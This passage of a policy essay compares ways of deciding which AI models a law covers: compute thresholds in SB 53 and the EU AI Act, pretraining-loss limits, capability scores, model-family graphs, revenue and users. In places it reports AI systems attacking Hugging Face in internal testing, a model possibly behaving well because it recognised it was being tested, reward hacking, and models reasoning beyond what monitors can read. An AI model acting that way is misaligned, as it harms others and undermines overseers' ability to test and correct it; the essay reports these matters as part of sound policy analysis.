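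Many independent developers adapt a large model that someone else trained. If a law counted the original training against them, even a hobbyist could exceed the threshold. SB 53 appears to avoid this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power.

A small firm's duties would depend on the rest of the law. If California changed only the compute threshold in SB 53, a firm with less than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It couldn't make misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. A federal law could impose heavier duties. Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, which answers much of Sacks's objection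 if the definition of "large" excludes small firms.

Both sides can cite the earlier example of 13 models from mid-2025. The 10²⁵ threshold missed fewer capable models, which supports Anthropic's argument, while the 10²⁶ threshold produced fewer false alarms, whose cost is Sacks's concern. If crossing the threshold only means filling in a short form, a false alarm costs a company little and the lower threshold makes more sense. Sacks has a stronger case if it means expensive audits, at least for companies far from the frontier.

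### The European experience

The EU has used the lower threshold, 10²⁵, since August 2025 and should offer the best evidence of how it works in practice, but little of that evidence is public. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but providers don't have to publish their notifications to the Commission. Epoch AI's count of 33 models gives a rough idea of how many could be affected, but it includes models that may not be on the European market and doesn't identify which ones providers have reported to the Commission.

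There appears to be no public record of a provider contesting the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, or of the Commission designating a model below 10²⁵. A lack of challenges would not show that the presumption is accurate. A provider bears the burden of proof and must keep complying while the Commission considers its arguments, so one with a mediocre model may decide that a challenge isn't worth the effort. It may also be reluctant to tell a regulator, and perhaps eventually its customers, that its expensive new model is well behind the best.

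The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, but it had not done so by late July 2026. California's legislature would have to pass a bill to change its own threshold, so the EU can respond more easily if evidence emerges against the one it chose.

### Federal restrictions without a compute threshold

In June 2026, the US government restricted particular models without using a compute threshold. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of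 GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Officials who chose models individually could act on test results or intelligence about a specific danger. They didn't need to know how much compute a model's training had used, and low compute wouldn't exempt a model. In principle, this would catch the models that Anthropic worries a compute threshold would miss.

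But a developer can't plan around criteria it doesn't know. With a compute threshold, it can work out before training whether the law will apply. Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat similar models alike, or how many dangerous models they miss. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The two Anthropic models were unavailable for almost three weeks, and without published criteria it is hard to say whether their capabilities justified this.

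The federal restrictions also applied to release, but the Hugging Face incident happened inside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family whose release OpenAI had limited, took part in the attack alongside a model that had not been released.

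## Other measures: loss, capability scores, model family graphs, money and users

Lawmakers who distrust compute thresholds could use other measures, such as how well a model predicts text, how it scores on many tests, which models it came from, or how much money and how many users its developer has. Few of these can, like training compute, be both known before training and at least partly checked by outsiders.

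| Measure | What it counts | How closely it follows capability | When the figure is available | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Very well within a model family, moderately across companies | Before training | Partly, from chips and costs |
| Pretraining loss | Errors in predicting text | Well for pretraining, but misses later gains | After pretraining, with forecasts earlier | Only with access to the pretrained model |
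| Capability index | Results on many benchmarks | Best of these for general ability, less well for one specific danger | After post-training | Yes for public models; internal ones need special access |
| Model family graph | Compute of a model and of the models it came from | Depends on which links count | Before training, if the developer knows the parent models' totals | Sometimes for open models, rarely for closed ones |
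| Revenue or research spending | The company's money | Loosely | Yearly | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Users | People or businesses with access | Hardly at all | After release | Only from the provider's records |

### Limits on pretraining loss

The most developed alternative is to compare models by pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should do this and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki thinks modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. He also published OpenAI's losses, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

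Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reproduces the central passage. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

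The first limit would have to come soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. At the recent pace, OpenAI's released models would reach Pachocki's range about five to six months after Astra's release. The company already has an unreleased model at 0.732, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

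Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's figures in return. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that he also considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because better algorithms now account for most of the progress. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

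Loss reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids one of the main weaknesses of a FLOP count. Pachocki also argues for loss because it is a single number that covers broad ability and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is later than they can estimate compute but earlier than they can test the finished model.

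The figures that Kaplan published show how closely loss follows capability. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
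| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

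Among the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards, the model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. The exception is the August internal model, which scored slightly below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. These models came from one company within about six months, so they probably had similar post-training.

Among the older models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This mismatch is Kaplan's first objection to a limit based on loss.

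Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they were released almost three years apart. A regulator who watched only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Since early 2026, the same regulator might instead have overestimated progress, because METR found that growth in ECI scores had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

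### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would keep improving if their loss stayed the same. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fitted this relationship:

ECI = a − bL + ct

L is the loss of the pretrained model, t is the release date, and a, b and c are constants. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. With L held constant, ECI rose by c, or 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so under a limit on loss, scores would still rise at about 52% of that pace.

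If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov considers this far from certain, since companies under a limit would put more effort into post-training. Anthropic's figures suggest that the remaining pace could be much higher. Between June 2024 and February 2025, its Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss, or about 16 points a year. Much of that gain came when Anthropic introduced reasoning training, which may have been a one-off.

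Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, but research would continue in the meantime. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would use the time to find better training methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point and prefers caps on computing power. If better methods accumulate under the limit, capability could jump when the limit ends.

### Comparing and checking losses

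The OpenAI and Anthropic losses in the table aren't on the same scale, partly because each company has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same passage. One splits it into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80, and the other into 400 tokens, with an average loss of 0.50. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so both models give the passage the same probability. Yet a rule that covered models with a loss below 0.70 per token would cover only the second model.

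Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for this, and gives 0.2 for both models in one example. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard.

Developers would also have to agree on the test text. OpenAI used its own code, and newer models may do better on it partly because their training focused more on code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. But in Ivanov's study, losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, and the main result hardly depended on which one it used. A regulator could test each model on a fresh sample that it keeps secret.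 This would be easy for open-weight models, but for closed ones the developer would have to give an evaluator access to the pretrained model, which it may never release.

### Gaming a limit on loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without harming the product. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers its loss. A developer could change how it does this, or train the model partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a higher loss would do the developer almost no harm.

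Ivanov's post gives an extreme example of how loss could fail to reflect ability. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks that loss is still harder to game than most other measures. That may be true for someone who wants a model to look better than it is. But a regulatory limit creates a reason to make a model look less capable, and worsening a prediction score is much easier than improving it.

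Kaplan also argues that a limit could make models less safe, because developers would put more reinforcement learning on smaller and cheaper pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing what its developer intended. A developer could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

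Kaplan supported this with results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. Misbehaviour scores fell as the models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The evidence is preliminary, as he acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested.

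Pachocki is more worried about stronger pretraining. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve too. So the disagreement over loss limits is partly about which stage of training is more dangerous, a question that four audit scores can't settle.

His counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning, but developers would also track a capability index such as ECI, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people are still involved. Evaluators embedded in each company would test its unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to allow this. After training a new frontier model, a developer would wait some days before using it for capabilities research. The proposal covers much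 more than loss does, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

### Thresholds on capability scores

A capability index measures the finished model, including gains from post-training. None of the state laws ties duties to a score on one. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows the use of benchmarks, but the Commission had not set a score by late July 2026.

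*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a more specific proposal by forecasters, would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. The government would track capability with an index such as ECI and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast. The index wouldn't decide which models the law covers, so a small error in one model's score would matter less than under a fixed threshold.

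Lifland and colleagues also suggest capping the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research. Their best guess for enforcing the cap is a rule based on dates, which are much easier to check than scores. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At that rate, nine months corresponds to roughly ten points.

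On the same trend, a fixed threshold set 14 points above the best current model would be out of date in about a year. Scores also have measurement error. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That interval is five points wide, equal to more than four months of progress. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, but its interval starts at 140.9, so a regulator with a threshold of 142 couldn't be confident that o1 had crossed it.

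The law would also have to specify one version of the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added many benchmarks, most of them internal. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version and 174 on Epoch's, so it would exceed a threshold of 175 on the first but not the second. Even a single version can change when its maintainers add benchmarks, and an unmodified old model could then cross a threshold.

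Developers now have commercial reasons to want high scores, but under a legal threshold based on those scores, a company near the threshold would gain by scoring slightly lower. It could submit results from tests that gave the model little thinking time, train the model to refuse certain questions, or lobby over which benchmarks to include. Lifland and colleagues recommend private benchmarks to make the index harder to game. These stop a developer from training on the answers, but a model could still underperform on them.

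Kaplan thinks an index is harder to push down than loss. To lower its score, a company must sell a worse product or misreport what the product can do, and auditors have a better chance of catching the misreporting. This argument is persuasive for models on sale but weaker for internal models, which have no customers. A company could also let its scores fall in subjects that few customers pay for.

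Evaluators can test a public model without special permission, though safeguards may interfere. For internal models, they depend on the developer both for access and for permission to publish the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could presumably demand more, but if a threshold relied on published assessments, outsiders could not check the result.

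### Whose compute counts in a model family

Developers often build on existing models, so a regulator has to decide which earlier training to count. A graph can show how the models are related, with a point for each model and an arrow from each parent to the models made from it. An arrow might stand for fine-tuning, distillation, or merging (combining the weights of several models).

Suppose Firm 1 pretrains model A with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights. Firm 2 fine-tunes A with another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make model B. Firm 3 then uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate answers from B and train a small model, C, on them.

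| Model | Count under SB 53 | Result in California | Result under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10²⁵ | Below the threshold | Firm 1 provides a model presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| B | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | A frontier model, but neither firm alone used more than 10²⁶ | Firm 2 also becomes a provider, because it added 37.5% of A's compute |
| C | At most 6 × 10²⁴ | Below the threshold | Below 10²⁵, so no presumption |

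SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, so B is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself used or intends to use. On a natural reading, B is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to report incidents involving it. If Firm 1 had done the same fine-tuning itself, the model would have been identical, but Firm 1 would have been covered.

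Under the European Commission's guidelines, the test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of A's training compute is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Firm 2's modification took more than that. If Firm 2 doesn't know A's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, because A is already in the systemic-risk category. The Commission treats these figures as indicative.

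One-third of the original model's training compute is a lot for a modification. The reinforcement learning that sharply raised the mathematics score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so a separate company that did this to somebody else's model would have stayed below the threshold. The threshold also rises with the size of the original model, so a firm that modifies a very large model can use more compute before it becomes a provider.

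C falls below both thresholds because neither count includes the compute used to train B, the model C learned from. A regulator could include that compute, which would bring C's total to 1.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But then practically every small model that learned from B would count as a frontier model, however little it had learned. Leaving out B's compute underestimates what C gained from B, while including all of it makes C look as capable as a model trained from scratch with that much compute.

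Merging models can cause double counting. Suppose two firms each fine-tune A with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third firm merges the results. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.7 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold. But both totals include A's training compute, and counting it once gives 9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model" and has no rule for a model with two preceding models.

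For open-weight models, outsiders can sometimes trace fine-tuning and merging by comparing the weights. Distillation is harder to detect because the student model needn't share any weights with its teacher. Developers of closed models rarely disclose all the models theirs were derived from.

A regulator could also set a threshold on a model's position in the graph, such as how many other models descend from it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois laws don't do this. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors similarly designate critical technology suppliers partly by how many financial firms depend on them. The number of a model's descendants would show how far a flaw in it might spread, but would be a poor measure of ability, since developers may choose a base model because it is cheap, small or free to use.

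### Money and users

The three state laws already use money, but only as a second test. Their heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easy to check from audited accounts, but it follows capability only loosely, because a company could build an extremely capable model and sell nothing. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales passed $500 million during 2027 would first count as large in 2028.

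Research spending is more closely tied to what makes models better than the compute used in a single training run. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total for one training run leaves out much of that compute. At the earlier rental estimate of about $112 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could spend about $1 billion on ten runs of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any of them crossing the American threshold. A threshold on yearly spending would cover that company before it finished any particular model.

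The broader argument for regulating companies is that many dangers come from how a company works. Its security, monitoring and internal use of AI affect all its models, including those it never releases. For example, OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three company-level measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

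Company thresholds can also misclassify firms. A large firm may spend billions on AI for advertising without building anything near the frontier, while a small one can distil a strong model cheaply. Regulators would also need a definition of AI research that accountants could apply. Once a company is covered, someone still has to decide which of its models need expensive tests, and that requires a way to measure the models.

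User numbers have the weakest connection to capability. A cheap, mediocre model could easily reach the 10,000 business users at which Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the EU market. The provider can count users only after release, and may never be able to count those of an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy.

A count of users is more useful for estimating how many people a fault could affect than for measuring what a model can do. Mythos 5.2, the restricted version of Fable 5.2, will have far fewer users, but it can do everything Fable 5.2 can and will refuse fewer requests.

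## Mistakes in reading thresholds, and designs that avoid them

A threshold determines which rules apply to a model, but people often also treat it as a finding about the model. Some of the resulting mistakes appear in published summaries of the laws, and others are easy to make because of how lawmakers and developers name their categories.

### What a threshold does not show

A model below a compute threshold may still be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment described SB 53 as covering "the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks" while sparing "less capable systems". This matches what legislators wanted but doesn't fit the models of 2026, since Anthropic says that some of its frontier models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extra computing at the time of use could also make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025),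 although most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model like GPT-4.

Specialised models can be dangerous with very little training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known chemical agents, and others were new compounds that might be at least as deadly.

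Crossing a threshold doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), SB 53 uses compute to determine "the extent of risk associated with" AI systems. But a large training run can produce a mediocre model, and a model that led the field two years ago may now add little to what people can already get elsewhere. Hooker points to xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that used about six times the 10²³ compute threshold for biology in President Biden's order. It didn't seem to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models.

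The thresholds in these laws are numbers of computing operations, and how capable a model a given number produces depends on the developer, the year and the type of model. A higher threshold therefore doesn't mean that a law covers more capable models. California's figure is ten times the EU's, but this doesn't show that California has set a higher standard of ability. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) might give that impression if taken literally, because it summarises the EU law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Similarly, Biden's order set its biology threshold a thousand times lower than its general one, but this doesn't mean that biology models are less dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models.

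Even when a model clearly has a dangerous capability, harm may be unlikely. The EU Act blurs the distinction between capability and risk by classifying every model with "high-impact capabilities" as posing "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler explain that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society can cope with an attack. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) compares using a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, when the same wattage could be running a refrigerator or passing through a dangling live wire.

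People can misread developers' safeguards too. OpenAI's precautionary classification of ChatGPT agent as High in biology can be mistaken for a finding that the model could help a novice build a weapon. Heim and Koessler would let regulators require some precautions on the basis of compute alone, before anyone has tested the model, and remove them if they prove unnecessary. Under such a rule, the safeguards would show only that the model was trained with a lot of compute. Treating safeguards as an admission that a model is dangerous would also give developers a reason to delay adopting them.

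The reverse mistake is to conclude that a model lacks a capability because it did poorly on a test. When a provider contests its model's status under the EU Act, a well-run benchmark can show that the model is far behind the best ones, but not that it is unable to help with a particular attack. Heim and Koessler warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answer. A provider contesting its model's status also has a reason to prefer low scores.

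### Compute as a first filter

Most of these mistakes come from expecting one number to determine both which models deserve attention and what to do about them. Heim and Koessler propose separating these decisions. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment. The results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs, apart from a few early precautions.

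They accept that compute is a crude guide to risk, because compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, all imperfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three correlations is 0.8 and nothing else connects compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.51, so compute would account for only about 26% of the variation in risk.

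Their case for compute therefore depends on its other advantages. They compare possible measures on six criteria:

| Criterion | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Follows risk | Roughly | More closely, though still imperfectly |
| Easy to measure | Yes, from the model's design or the hardware | No, and experts disagree about methods |
| Hard to evade | Yes, if training methods stay the same | No, since a developer can choose the tests or aim for low scores |
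| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | No, and forecasts are unreliable |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes, with help from companies that rent out chips | With difficulty, since they need access to the model |
| Follows the developer's resources | Yes | Mostly, because capability has come largely from compute |

The last criterion matters because a company that can afford an enormous training run can probably also afford to test the result.

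Other regulators already use simple filters like this to decide which cases need closer study. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and American environmental assessments, in which officials study a contaminant's danger in detail only if it exceeds a certain concentration.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about registration, where a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on release would need much better evidence than a FLOP count.

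The proposal's advice to count only pretraining compute has become outdated. Heim and Koessler gave that advice in 2024 because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and never more than about 14% in the large models they knew of. By 2025, DeepSeek had used about 20% of its reasoning model's compute after pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research service, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model.

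Heim and Koessler also expected that post-training would not let a model match one pretrained with several orders of magnitude more compute. That still looks broadly right, since Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was a tenfold gain. But a tenfold gain is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for such gains by setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower. Under this approach, a regulator worried about the capabilities a model could reach with 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in 2024 would have set the threshold at 10²⁵.

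Both the EU and California have adopted parts of the two-stage design. Heim and Koessler judged the EU Act mostly consistent with it, provided that its codes of practice tie the stricter safeguards to test results. For models above the compute threshold, California relies on developers' own frameworks. According to the California Assembly, committee amendments to an earlier version of SB 53 would have gone further by requiring developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and document what they did about it.

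### Hooker's alternatives

One of Hooker's recommendations is to replace fixed thresholds with ones that move automatically, like the EU's threshold for risk of poverty, which is 60% of median income. A regulator could rank models every year and audit the top 5% or 10%. Its workload would be predictable, and it would always examine some current models.

Hooker would also base the ranking on an index of several measures, of which compute would be at most one. Regulators would first state which risks worry them and then choose relevant tests. They would compare similar models, for example by ranking biological models separately from general-purpose ones. If they kept counting FLOP, they would need to specify how to count it for systems that combine several models.

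Heim and Koessler criticised Hooker's essay for lacking nuance about what thresholds are for, but both sides want regulators to look at more than compute. They differ mainly on whether the extra measures belong in the filter or after it. An index that includes benchmark results can identify a small but very capable model that a compute filter would miss, but nobody can calculate the index until the model exists.

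A percentage threshold also depends on which models the regulator counts. Suppose it audits the top 5% of 200 models, which is ten. If developers then release 400 minor variants of small models, the top 5% grows to 30, although the strong models haven't changed. The regulator would also audit ten of the original 200 models whether none of them were dangerous or 15 were.

Averaging scores can also hide a very high score in one area. Suppose an index gives equal weight to compute, general ability and biology, each scored out of 100. A model with scores of 20, 30 and 95 averages 48, while one with 60 on everything averages 60. A cut-off of 55 would miss the first model, even though it is better at biology. The regulator could instead flag any model with one very high score, but would then get more false alarms.

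### What the filter misses

A test can only catch dangerous models that the compute filter selects for testing. Suppose that ten out of 100 models are dangerous (all numbers in this example are invented). Each test costs $1 million. Testing identifies 80% of the dangerous models it is run on and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The regulator can set the filter at a high, middle or low level, or test every model. Fractions in the table are averages.

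| Compute filter | Models tested | Dangerous: found | Dangerous: tested but missed | Dangerous: never tested | Harmless: wrongly flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | $10 million |
| Middle | 30 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.2 | $30 million |
| Low | 60 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 5.1 | $60 million |
| None | 100 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 9 | $100 million |

The high filter is useful because it selects only a tenth of the models but half of the dangerous ones, five times as many as the regulator would expect from choosing ten models at random. It also leaves five dangerous models untested.

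Lowering the filter from high to middle finds 2.4 more dangerous models for $20 million, or about $8 million each. Each additional model costs about $38 million to find when the filter goes from middle to low, and $50 million when it is removed. How far to lower the filter depends on how much harm a missed model could do. If the harm could run to billions of dollars, even removing the filter might be worth paying for.

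A better test would not solve the problem. The share of dangerous models that the regulator finds is:

share found = f × t

Here f is the share of dangerous models that pass the filter, and t is the share of those models that the test finds. With the high filter, f is 0.5, so even a perfect test would find only five of the ten dangerous models. The imperfect test finds 6.4 with the middle filter.

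The same figures show that treating the filter or the test as a verdict can be misleading. With the middle filter, only 27% of the models above the threshold are dangerous, and 74% of those that the test flags are. Among the models that the test clears, 7.5% are dangerous, compared with 2.9% of those that were too small to be tested. A model that passes the test is therefore more likely to be dangerous than an untested one, because the filter had already selected a riskier group.

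The regulator could also test some models below the threshold. Suppose it tests the ten with the best public benchmark scores, and these include both of the untested dangerous models. It would find 1.6 more dangerous models on average, at about $6 million each, which is cheaper than lowering the filter. If it chose ten at random instead, each dangerous model found would cost about $44 million. Random tests could still help the regulator estimate how many dangerous models the filter misses, but it would need a large sample, because a sample of ten would include neither dangerous model about 73% of the time.

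According to Stan (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but its evaluation unit has only 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The unit could study all the models closely if there were 25, but with 2,007 it would have to rely almost entirely on what the providers reported.

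### Keeping a threshold current

Any fixed threshold goes out of date, but which way it should move depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to keep covering models with a certain level of ability must lower the threshold as methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after two years. A regulator that wants to cover only the leading models must raise the threshold as training runs grow. If the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year, the same 10²⁵ threshold would have to rise to about 2 × 10²⁶ after two years.

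In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ so that it would cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that the existing threshold would include too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Anthropic's disclosure makes that advice look risky, because the higher threshold might have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The simplest way to update a threshold is to review it on a schedule. Erben and colleagues suggest twice a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest at least every couple of months. California's review is annual, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains it as a response to "scope creep", as more models pass 10²⁶. Fixed timetables seem to help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely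 to review their rules when they had a clear deadline. But a review can change a threshold only if somebody has the power to act on it, and in California only the legislature can change the figure.

Alternatively, the threshold could move automatically with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that through 2028, 14 to 16 models a year would use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest run, while the number above any fixed threshold would grow by more each year. A threshold that moves with the largest run would therefore suit an office with a fixed number of staff.

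But such a threshold wouldn't necessarily cover the most capable models. The largest run in Epoch AI's database is GPT-6 Astra's, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold today would be a tenth of that, 9.4 × 10²⁵. That is almost the same as California's and would leave out nearly the same models. If a company then trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷, and a new model trained with as much compute as Astra would no longer be covered. Erben and colleagues add that developers couldn't plan around such a threshold, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to move it.

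Regulators can also designate individual models by capability, as the EU Act allows. Of these methods, only designation can deal with a single exceptional model without changing the rules for everyone else. Erben and colleagues argue that the EU's threshold doesn't have to be perfect because the Commission has this power. That is true only if officials learn about the models the threshold misses, and public benchmarks won't help them find a model that a company uses only internally.

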